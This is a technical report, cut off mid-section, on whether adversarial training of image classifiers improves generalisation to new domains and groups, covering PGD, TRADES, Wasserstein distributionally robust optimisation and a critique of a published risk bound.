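# Does adversarial training improve out-of-distribution generalisation? Evidence and risk guarantees across domains and groups

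## Adversarial training, new domains and groups: what is being asked

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, to inputs that an optimisation procedure has altered slightly to raise the model's error. Researchers developed it as a defence against attacks that use such inputs. A classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel an altered copy that looks identical to a person, and training on such copies makes these errors less likely. Out-of-distribution generalisation, which is how well a model performs on data from a different source than its training data, appears to be a separate problem because it involves no attacker. Whether adversarial training improves it too depends a good deal on what counts as an improvement.

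A classifier that learned to name animals from ordinary photographs may later be given pencil sketches, or a picture of a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a commercial image-labelling service on pictures of cows in several settings. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with confidence 0.99. For a cow by the sea, the top five labels included water and beach but no animal.

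They then measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. A network trained at ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19.06% of animal images from those same locations and 41.04% of images from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the scenery around the animal explains only part of the failure.

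### Risk, and the usual way of lowering it

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L(\theta;x,y)$ for the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. The risk of a model on a data distribution $P$ is its expected loss, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the $n$ training examples:

$$R_P(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(\theta;x,y)],\qquad \hat R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

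Nobody has all of $P$, so $R_P$ can't be computed exactly. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) instead picks the $\theta$ with the smallest $\hat R(\theta)$. It is the standard way to train a classifier and the baseline for the rest of this report. Excess risk is the difference between a model's risk and the lowest risk in the model class $\Theta$, $R_P(\theta)-\min_{\theta'\in\Theta}R_P(\theta')$. If the best network in the class errs on 3% of images and the trained one on 5%, the excess risk (counting errors as the loss) is two percentage points, even if the trained network makes no mistakes on the training set.

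With enough data, the empirical risk approaches the true risk, so minimising one comes close to minimising the other. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that this argument requires the training and test data to come from the same distribution. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee that a model trained on photographs by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) will perform well on sketches.

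### Training against the worst nearby input

Adversarial training (AT) replaces the loss at each input with the highest loss anywhere near it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its standard form:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

In practice the average runs over the training sample. The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the adversary may make, and how that change is measured depends on the norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change in each pixel to $\varepsilon$, while the $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

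Such small changes can do damage because images have so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this for a linear classifier with score $w\cdot x+b$ and labels $y=\pm1$. The worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ moves each coordinate $x_i$ by $\varepsilon$ in the direction $-y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which cuts the margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. With $n$ coordinates and weights of average magnitude $m$, the cut is $\varepsilon mn$, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same.

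A deep network has no such formula, so the inner maximum needs a search. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss:

1. Start at a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the training image.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel up or down by a fixed step $\alpha$, following the sign of its gradient.
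4. Pull back any pixel that now lies more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value (the projection).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the loss at the perturbed image.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, in seven steps of size 2. Seven steps could move a value by 14, so projection is needed to keep the change within 8. The trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

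The drop from 50.0% to 45.8% shows that PGD gives only a lower estimate of the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that gradient methods will not find much higher losses, but it does not rule out worse perturbations that those methods miss. The search also means that AT can take up to fifty times as much computation as standard training, according to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020).

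Two variants try to give up less accuracy on clean images. One mixes clean and perturbed losses, with $\delta^*$ the perturbation that the search returns:

$$\lambda\,L(\theta;x,y)+(1-\lambda)\,L(\theta;x+\delta^*,y).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used $\lambda=0.5$ with a one-step attack on handwritten digits, and error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. So AT can improve clean accuracy, at least on an easy task where training and test digits come from the same source. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) recommends the same mixture with PGD, again to keep clean accuracy up.

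The other variant is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into natural error (the model is wrong about the clean input) and boundary error (the model is right, but its decision boundary passes within $\varepsilon$). The training loss has a term for each:

$$L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

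Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's vector of label probabilities, and the second term, which does not use the true label, penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

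Raising $\beta$ makes a model more robust but less accurate on clean data. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. Their toy example makes it plausible that no training method could avoid some trade-off of this kind. In it, the inputs are points on a line, and the labels alternate between segments of width $\varepsilon$. The perfect classifier makes no errors on clean points, but an adversary can make it wrong on every point by pushing each one into the next segment. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Real images may not have this structure.

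### How the test data can differ

For the animal classifier, at least three things can change between training and use. First, every picture may have the same kind of corruption, such as noise or blur, while the animals and places stay the same. Such corruption occurs naturally in camera-trap pictures. *WildIng* (2026), which tests animal recognition across the African savanna and the American Southwest, lists poor light at night and motion blur among the difficulties of its American images.

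The pictures may also come from a new domain, meaning a data distribution with its own source or style. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) define domain generalisation as learning from $M$ training domains with distributions $P^1,\dots,P^M$, no two alike, to reach low risk on a target domain whose distribution differs from all of them. The learner sees no data from the target domain. In their example, a model is trained on sketches, cartoons and paintings and tested on photographs. In domain adaptation, a related problem, the learner also gets data from the target domain, often without labels.

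Domain-adversarial training (DANN), which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, belongs to that related problem and has little in common with AT beyond the word "adversarial". It trains a network's internal features so that a second classifier cannot tell which domain an image came from, and it does not perturb the inputs.

Finally, the kinds of picture may stay the same while their proportions change. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, calls this subpopulation shift and distinguishes it from domain generalisation, though some of its data involve both. The standard small example is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. A group is a combination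 of a label and an attribute, here a type of bird and a type of background, which gives four groups. Most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

An ERM model reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images with the same mix, and 60.0% on its worst group. The average can hide this because the rare groups weigh so little: a model that missed every waterbird on land would lose only about 1.2 points if that group made up the same share of the test. Hence the interest in the worst group. If $R_g$ is the risk on group $g$ and a test set contains the groups in proportions $q_g$, then

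$$\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)\ \le\ \max_g R_g(\theta),$$

so low risk on the worst group covers every possible mix. It does not cover changes inside a group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the worst-group accuracy of one earlier method fell by about 34.7% once the make-up of the minority group itself changed.

### New features, or old features with a new meaning

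Underneath these cases lies a distinction that matters more for choosing a method. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, divide the features of an input into those that determine the label (the shape of the cow) and the rest (the scenery, the drawing style). Among the rest, some values occur in only one of the two environments, training or test. Call that set $\mathcal S$. Others occur in both; call that set $\mathcal T$. With $p$ and $q$ for the training and test distributions, they define diversity shift and correlation shift as

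$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. A classifier trained only on photographs and tested only on sketches faces a diversity shift of 1 in drawing style. For correlation shift, suppose the training and test data each contain equal numbers of cows and camels. In training, 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand, and at test the proportions are reversed. Grass and sand are each as common as before, so the diversity shift is zero. Each background contributes $0.5\times(0.8+0.8)=0.8$ to the integral, and half the total gives a correlation shift of 0.8. The cow on the beach is an example of diversity shift if the training set has no beaches, and of correlation shift if it has beaches with other animals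 on them.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates diversity shift to covariate shift, where the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. Correlation shift is harder to detect. Ye and colleagues tested measures of shift on handwritten digits coloured red or green, varying how much the link between colour and digit changed from training to test. Their estimate of correlation shift rose from 0.00 when the link was unchanged to 0.67 when it was reversed. The Wasserstein distance (the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, which they call earth mover's distance) rose only from 0.06 to 0.08.

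They also compared ERM with fifteen methods designed for out-of-distribution data, and none beat it consistently on both kinds of shift. Their scoring is coarse. One method earned a point over ERM for reaching 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%, although the method's own figure had an error bar of 0.6. The fifteen methods did not include AT in the sense used here.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

Papers on AT and generalisation report at least three things that readers easily confuse: whether robustness to attack carries over to a new domain, whether accuracy on clean images from that domain improves, and whether accuracy on the worst group improves.

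For a target domain $T$, robustness concerns the attacked risk $R_T^{\varepsilon}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_T[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta;x+\delta,y)]$, and clean accuracy concerns the clean risk $R_T(\theta)$. Since $\delta=0$ is allowed, $R_T\le R_T^{\varepsilon}$, so a model with low attacked risk in the new domain must also have low clean risk there. However, adversarial training lowers the attacked risk only on the training domains, and ERM may still have a lower clean risk on the target.

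That is what happened when Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained on three of the four styles in Wang and colleagues' illustration and tested on the one left out, taking each style in turn. (Their printed objective averages over the target domain, but in the experiments the target stayed unseen until the test.) They used the mixed loss with $\lambda=0.5$ and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255:

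| Training | Clean accuracy, target domain | Accuracy under attack, target domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.24% | 0.34% |
| Mixed loss with PGD | 75.29% | 56.69% |
| TRADES | 72.32% | 57.96% |

Much of the mixed-loss model's robustness carried over to the new domain, compared with its score of 76.00% under the same attack on its training domains. However, clean accuracy in the new domain fell by about five points. The result is a success if the question is only whether "robustness generalises", but ERM would have been the better choice for classifying unfamiliar pictures.

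Neither column is relevant to groups. A radius of 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two brightness levels out of 255, which is far too little to turn the lake behind a bird into a forest. If AT changes how much a model relies on the background, it must do so less directly than by showing the model birds in new places.

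## How robustness to moved inputs becomes robustness to shifted distributions

Adversarial training (AT) protects a model against an adversary who moves one input at a time, whereas a new domain replaces the whole data distribution. Theorists connect the two using Wasserstein distances. With a suitable distance, the AT objective equals the worst risk over a set of shifted distributions.

### Distances between distributions

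Suppose that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ each consist of 100 equally likely labelled images. A transport plan pairs every image in $P$ with one in $Q$, and each pair counts as a move. For distributions in general, a plan $\pi$ is a joint distribution over pairs $(z,z')$, with $z=(x,y)$ following $P$ and $z'=(x',y')$ following $Q$, so it can also split the probability at one point between several destinations. The length of a move is

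$$d(z,z')=\begin{cases}\|x-x'\| & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

which lets a plan change an image but never its label. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ is the smallest root-mean-square move that any plan can achieve. For $W_\infty$, only the longest move in a plan counts, and the distance is the smallest value that this longest move can take:

$$W_2(P,Q)=\inf_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[d(z,z')^2]\big)^{1/2},\qquad W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_\pi\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_\pi\ d(z,z').$$

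The essential supremum is the maximum, ignoring events of probability zero. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) shows that the distance $W_p$ never decreases as the exponent $p$ increases from 2, and that its limit is $W_\infty$, so $W_2\le W_\infty$.

If one of the 100 images moves by $10r$ and the rest stay where they are, the root-mean-square move is $\sqrt{100r^2/100}=r$, but the longest move is $10r$. So the set of distributions within $W_2$ distance $r$ of $P$ (the $W_2$ ball of radius $r$) includes some in which a few images have moved much farther than $r$, whereas the $W_\infty$ ball of radius $r$ limits every image's move to $r$, as the perturbation radius does in AT.

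Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model that minimises the worst risk over a stated set of distributions. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Some versions of DRO only reweight the training examples. Versions that use a Wasserstein ball also cover distributions with images that aren't in the training set, which makes them the more natural choice for new domains.

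### The identity behind the subject

For a fixed model $\theta$ and radius $r$,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le r}R_Q(\theta)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}L(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The right side is the adversarial training objective with $\varepsilon=r$. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) states this as the $p=\infty$ case of a general duality between Wasserstein balls and perturbed losses.

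For any $Q$ in the ball, some plan pairs each example $(x',y)$ from $Q$ with an example $(x,y)$ from $P$ that has the same label and lies within $r$ of it. The adversary could have moved $x$ to $x'$, so $L(\theta;x',y)$ is at most the highest loss within $r$ of $x$. Averaging this inequality over the plan shows that $R_Q(\theta)$ is at most the AT objective for every $Q$ in the ball.

It remains to find a distribution whose risk is that high. Send every $x$ to the neighbour $x^*$ within $r$ where the loss is highest, keep its label, and call the result $Q^*$. No input has moved further than $r$, so $Q^*$ belongs to the ball, and its ordinary risk is the AT objective by construction. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) uses this half of the argument with a ball that limits only the average move. That ball is larger, so it yields an upper bound on the attacked risk and not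 an equality. (The proof needs a worst neighbour to exist for every input, as it does when the loss is continuous.)

Suppose a model misclassifies 4 of 100 test inputs and correctly classifies another 11 that lie within $r$ of its decision boundary. An adversary who can move each input by up to $r$ can push those 11 across the boundary, but cannot make the model misclassify the other 85. With errors as the loss, the worst-case error rate over the $W_\infty$ ball is therefore 15%. Most shifts in the ball cause fewer errors, because only a shift tailored to this model would move all 11 inputs across the boundary and leave the 4 existing errors in place.

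The worst case is higher over the $W_2$ ball of the same radius. The adversary can now move inputs by squared distances that total $100r^2$, and moving the 11 nearby inputs across the boundary takes at most $11r^2$. If the other 85 inputs all lie $2r$ from the boundary, moving each one across takes $4r^2$, so the remaining $89r^2$ is enough for 22 more errors. The worst-case error is then at least 37%.

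AT is a form of DRO with a $W_\infty$ ball around the training sample. This identity alone doesn't give guarantees for a ball around the true distribution, which require finite-sample theorems such as those in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021). It also doesn't ensure that PGD finds the worst perturbations, so the loss PGD finds may be lower than the risk on some distribution in the ball.

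Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, derive the equivalence using a transport cost that is zero for moves of up to $\varepsilon$ and infinite for larger ones. They use it to work out how the adversarial risk measured on a sample fluctuates around its expected value. Their results concern an idealised problem that allows every possible classifier and so don't apply directly to a neural network of fixed size.

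### A price on movement in place of a limit

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, wanted a version of the inner maximum that gradient methods could provably solve. They started from a ball that limits the average cost of a move. With squared Euclidean distance as the cost, this is a $W_2$ ball, and its size $\rho$ is the square of the radius. Finding the worst distribution in it is intractable for a deep network at an arbitrary $\rho$, so they dropped the limit and charged the adversary a price $\gamma$ per unit of squared distance. The loss at each example becomes

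$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)=\sup_{x'}\big\{L(\theta;x',y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2\big\}.$$

A duality theorem links the price to the ball:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(P,Q)^2\le\rho}R_Q(\theta)=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)]\big\}.$$

One direction of the theorem follows from the definition of $\phi_\gamma$. For any $x'$, the loss $L(\theta;x',y)$ is at most $\phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)+\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2$. Averaging over a transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ whose mean squared move is at most $\rho$ gives $R_Q(\theta)\le\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma]+\gamma\rho$, so every $\gamma\ge 0$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk over such $Q$. The harder direction is proving that the bound equals the worst-case risk when minimised over $\gamma$.

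Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example $(x,y)$.
2. Starting from $x$, climb $L(\theta;x',y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2$ by gradient ascent on $x'$ (fifteen steps in the experiments).
3. Update the weights by gradient descent on the loss at the point found, with the label unchanged.

Unlike PGD, this method has no projection step. Inputs move further where the loss is steep than where it is flat. If the loss has slope $g$ near $x$, the best move is about $g/(2\gamma)$, so a slope of 4 gives a move of 0.2 when $\gamma=10$ and 0.05 when $\gamma=40$.

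The penalty weight $\gamma$ must be large enough to outweigh the curvature of the loss. Suppose that the second derivative of the loss along any line in input space is at most $K$. Squared distance has second derivative 2, so the expression in step 2 has second derivative at most $K-2\gamma$. Once $\gamma$ exceeds $K/2$, this is negative everywhere, so the expression has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it quickly. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as $\gamma\ge K$, for any penalty at least as curved as half the squared distance. With a smaller $\gamma$ there may be several peaks, and the search can stop at the wrong one. Networks built from rectified linear units, the most common kind, have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite $K$ exists for them. Finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units instead.

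In return, the method comes with a certificate. For a loss with a fixed upper limit, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, and for all $\theta$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ at once,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(P,Q)^2\le\rho}R_Q(\theta)\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\epsilon_n(t).$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution, and $\epsilon_n(t)$ is an error term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and grows with the size of the model class. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, $\gamma=10$, and the average of $\phi_\gamma$ is 0.30. For a root-mean-square move of 0.1, so that $\rho=0.01$, the bound is $0.40+\epsilon_n(t)$. For a move of 0.27, the first two terms sum to more than 1, so the bound is vacuous because it holds for every model. A smaller $\gamma$ would make the bound grow more slowly with $\rho$, but the search for $\phi_\gamma$ would then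 lose its guarantee.

The error term is a more serious problem. Sinha and colleagues concede that it can become prohibitively large for deep networks, and they leave it out of their plots of the certificate. They also give a version without the error term, which bounds the loss under perturbations of a fixed set of test examples but doesn't guarantee anything about new ones.

On handwritten digits, the chosen penalty made the inner problem provably easy to solve for 98% of the training images. When the penalty was halved, this failed for more than 10% of them. The method resisted small attacks better than PGD training did, but did worse against large ones. Both had at least 99% accuracy on clean images. Yi and colleagues object that the required penalty can be too large to be practical.

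In the experiment closest to a new domain, Sinha and colleagues trained an ordinary and a robust controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, then tested both under physics not used in training. Episodes could last up to 400 steps. With a pole of twice the mass, the ordinary controller averaged 150 steps and the robust one 334. Under stronger gravity, the averages were 190 and 399. These gains are large, but each controller was a table over a few hundred states, and the comparison included no other robust method.

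### Training from a single domain

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two image domains are. A grey digit and the same digit in red differ at many pixels but have the same label. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, therefore measured the move from $x$ to $x'$ in the network's own features. If $g(x)$ is the output of the last hidden layer, the size of the move is $\tfrac12\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2^2$, and it is again infinite if the label changes. The adversary can change an image's pixels freely as long as its features stay close.

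Their procedure also keeps the perturbed images. In each round, it trains the network briefly, copies each image, and perturbs the copies to increase the loss minus $\gamma$ times the feature cost. It then adds the copies to the data set under their original labels. After $K$ rounds, the network trains on the enlarged data set. When $\gamma$ is large, this acts roughly like an extra penalty on examples where the model gives the right label a low probability.

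The main test used 10,000 images from MNIST, a set of grey handwritten digits, as the only training domain, and four other digit collections as targets. Volpi and colleagues tried eleven prices, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$, with one to four rounds each:

| Target domain | ERM | $\gamma=1$, four rounds | Range over all 44 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.3% | 33.5% | 28.4–34.6% |
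| MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds) | 54.8% | 58.4% | 53.9–60.1% |
| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6% | 44.1% | 40.5–45.0% |
| USPS (digits from scanned post) | 78.9% | 76.8% | 75.8–78.8% |

Accuracy rose by three to five points on the three domains that look least like MNIST. On USPS, which closely resembles MNIST, all 44 settings did worse than ERM, though many of the differences are within the error bars. The paper attributes the drop to training for the worst case, which neglects domains similar to MNIST.

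Changing the penalty $\gamma$ had little effect on accuracy, even though $\gamma$ should set the size of the ball. After four rounds, accuracy on house numbers was 32.8% at $\gamma=10^{-6}$ and 34.0% at $\gamma=10^4$, a ten-billion-fold increase in the penalty. The number of rounds had a clearer effect: at $\gamma=1$, going from one to four raised accuracy from 28.4% to 33.5%. The weak effect of $\gamma$ makes it doubtful that the gains come from protection over a ball of a particular size, as the theory claims. Fifteen steps of ascent may not get near the maximum that the theory assumes. The set of distributions in the ball also changes during training, because the features that define distance change.

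Results on computer-generated street scenes were more uneven. The task was to label every pixel, and the score, from 0 to 100, measured how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. The method raised the score from 13.2 to 22.9 for a network trained on images of a motorway at night and tested on a city in spring. But when the network was trained on spring images of that city, the method lowered the score in nine of ten tests on other locations.

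Later work has kept the idea of hard synthetic examples but changed what the adversary may do. In *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the adversary choose the settings of whole-image transformations and kept a penalty on feature distance. They also adjusted the learning rate according to how fast small changes in the weights grow during training. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they trained on one style, tested on the other three, and averaged accuracy over the choice of training style. ERM reached 57.80%, the 2018 method 61.11%, and theirs 69.46%. AdvST, an earlier method that also searches over image transformations, had already achieved most of the gain over the 2018 method, at 67.06%. On DomainNet, a harder benchmark with 345 classes, the new method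 averaged only 28.15%.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, argue that such augmentation can't cover styles far from the training domain, so they generate training pictures with a text-to-image model. Their method learns a numerical prompt for each new style, pushing it away from the styles already stored while keeping the object recognisable. They report better results than earlier single-domain methods. But the prompts are trained to differ from the stored styles rather than to raise the classifier's loss, so the method is no longer linked to a worst case over a Wasserstein ball. The image model was also trained on a great many pictures, quite possibly including some in the target styles, so the method is "single domain" only in a loose sense.

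### What the ball leaves out

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that researchers choose the perturbation radius in ordinary AT so that the change is slight or even invisible. Many harmless changes between domains are much larger. For example, brightening every image by 0.2 of the pixel range raises each pixel value by $0.2\times255=51$ levels, which is about six times a common $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, or 8 levels.

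No other transport plan brings the brightened distribution closer, even one that pairs each brightened image with a different original that was already bright. The average pixel value over the whole distribution has risen by 51/255 (ignoring pixels that were already near white), so under any pairing some image must move at least that far. The $W_\infty$ distance is therefore 51/255, and the brightened distribution lies well outside the ball. The model may still classify brightened images correctly, but the identity does not guarantee it. Yi and colleagues state explicitly that their bounds do not apply to the step from photographs to cartoons, where most pixels change.

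Raising the radius to 51/255 would include the brightened images, along with every other pattern of changes up to 51 levels per pixel. Some of those patterns would hide the object, yet the model would still have to give the original label. Sinha and colleagues warn that large $\ell_\infty$ attacks can make images unrecognisable to people. An adversary restricted to changes shared across a whole domain would avoid most of these patterns.

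No radius helps when the labels change. If two hospitals disagree about which scans count as abnormal, the same image has different labels in each, and relabelling it counts as moving it an infinite distance. Class proportions must also stay the same, as Kim and Kwon point out. If cows make up half of the training images and 60% of the test images, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets is infinite, even if every picture looks familiar.

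Correlation shift causes a similar failure. Suppose again that 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand, and that the test data reverse these proportions. A classifier that looks only at the background errs on 10% of the training distribution. Turning grass into sand takes large changes to many pixels, so plausibly no image lies within $r$ of the classifier's decision boundary. If so, its worst-case error over the ball is also 10%, yet it errs on 90% of the reversed data.

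## The published bound on risk under shifted distributions

The identity between AT and a $W_\infty$ ball involves the true distribution, but a learner has only a sample from it. Yi and colleagues tried to close this gap with a theorem that bounds an adversarially trained model's risk on every distribution in the ball. They published it in 2021 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and the formulas below follow their preprint. Their main conclusion is that this risk shrinks like $1/\sqrt n+1/T$, ignoring logarithms, for $n$ training examples and $T$ training steps. The dependence on $n$ is right, but the constant multiplying it is so large that the bound is vacuous even for very small colour photographs.

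### Input robustness and the main theorem

The theorem starts from a property that a model can have however it was trained. Call a model input-robust at radius $\rho$ with tolerance $\kappa$ if perturbations of size up to $\rho$ change its loss by at most $\kappa$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\big|L(\theta;x+\delta,y)-L(\theta;x,y)\big|\Big]\le\kappa.$$

A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly input-robust ($\kappa=0$) but useless. Input-robustness therefore matters only when the loss on unperturbed data is also low.

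Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and $M$, that an input has $d_0$ coordinates, and that no two inputs are further apart than $D$ in the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute differences). Theorem 1 of Yi and colleagues takes a model that is input-robust on the training sample at $\ell_\infty$ radius $2r$ with tolerance $\kappa$. With probability at least $1-\eta$ over the draw of the sample,

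$$\Big|\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le r}R_Q(\theta)-\hat R(\theta)\Big|\ \le\ \kappa+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d_0)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/\eta)}{n}}.$$

The proof is a covering argument:

1. Cut the space of possible images into $N$ cells, so small that two images in the same cell differ by at most $r$ in any coordinate.
2. Use the $W_\infty$ identity to replace the worst-case risk over the ball with the attacked risk under $P$.
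3. Compare each possible image with the training images in its cell. The two differ by at most $r$ and the adversary adds at most another $r$, so the perturbed image lies within $2r$ of the training image. Input robustness at radius $2r$ then limits the average difference in loss to $\kappa$.
4. Correct for uneven sampling. If cell $j$ has probability $p_j$ but contains $n_j$ of the $n$ training images, the mismatch costs at most $M\sum_j|n_j/n-p_j|$.
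5. Bound that sum. The probability that it reaches $s$ is at most $2^Ne^{-ns^2/2}$, and setting this equal to $\eta$ gives $s=\sqrt{(2N\log2+2\log(1/\eta))/n}$.

The preprint omits the factor 2 in front of $N\log 2$, which makes no practical difference. Because of step 3, robustness at radius $2r$ yields a guarantee only at radius $r$. That step also assumes that images within $2r$ of each other share a label.

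Steps 4 and 5 don't involve the model, so the bound holds for networks of any size. Yi and colleagues present this as an advantage over the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, whose error term grows with the model class. But the number of cells must be small relative to the number of training images. With 50,000 images, 100 cells and $\eta=0.05$, the sampling term is $0.054M$. With 100,000 cells it is $1.67M$, more than the largest possible loss. The bound can be informative only if there are fewer than about 36,000 cells.

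### The numbers for CIFAR-10

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so $d_0=3{,}072$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, $D$ is at most 3,072, the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. For the common radius $r=8/255$, the exponent in Theorem 1 is

$$\frac{2D}{r^2}+1=\frac{6{,}144}{(8/255)^2}+1=6{,}242{,}401,$$

and the base is $2d_0=6{,}144$. The resulting number of cells has more than 23 million digits, and the theorem divides it by $n=50{,}000$. Quadrupling the training set would halve the sampling term, as the rate $1/\sqrt n$ promises, but with no useful effect.

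A larger radius lowers the exponent, but not enough to make the bound useful. Pixel values span a range of 1, so at $r=1$ an adversary could turn any image into any other, and the exponent is still 6,145. The sampling term falls below $M$ only when $r$ exceeds about 148. Yi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255. The theorem halves the training radius, so this corresponds to $r=1/255$ and an exponent of about 400 million.

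Part of the trouble is the way they count cells. The exponent changes with the units: on a 0–255 scale, with $r=8$, it is 24,481. A number of cells can't depend on units, so a square on $D$ seems to be missing. With $D^2/r^2$ as the exponent, the value is about 9.6 billion on either scale. An ordinary grid does far better than either version:

| Number of cells for CIFAR-10 | $r=8/255$ | $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|
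| Formula in Theorem 1 | about $10^{23{,}600{,}000}$ | about $10^{23{,}280}$ |
| Grid with cells of width $r$ | about $10^{4{,}624}$ | 1 |
| Largest number that gives an informative bound | about 36,000 | about 36,000 |

The grid still fails at any radius below 1. Any two of the $2^{3072}$ images whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 differ by 1 in at least one coordinate, so each image needs its own cell. A covering argument over all possible images therefore cannot work at this size, however the cells are counted. Photographs occupy only a small part of that space, and researchers have tried to exploit this in some later bounds.

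### The version for average movement

Theorem 2 covers the $W_2$ ball, where a few images may move much further than $r$. It requires input robustness at $\ell_2$ radius $2r/\kappa$, and the right side becomes

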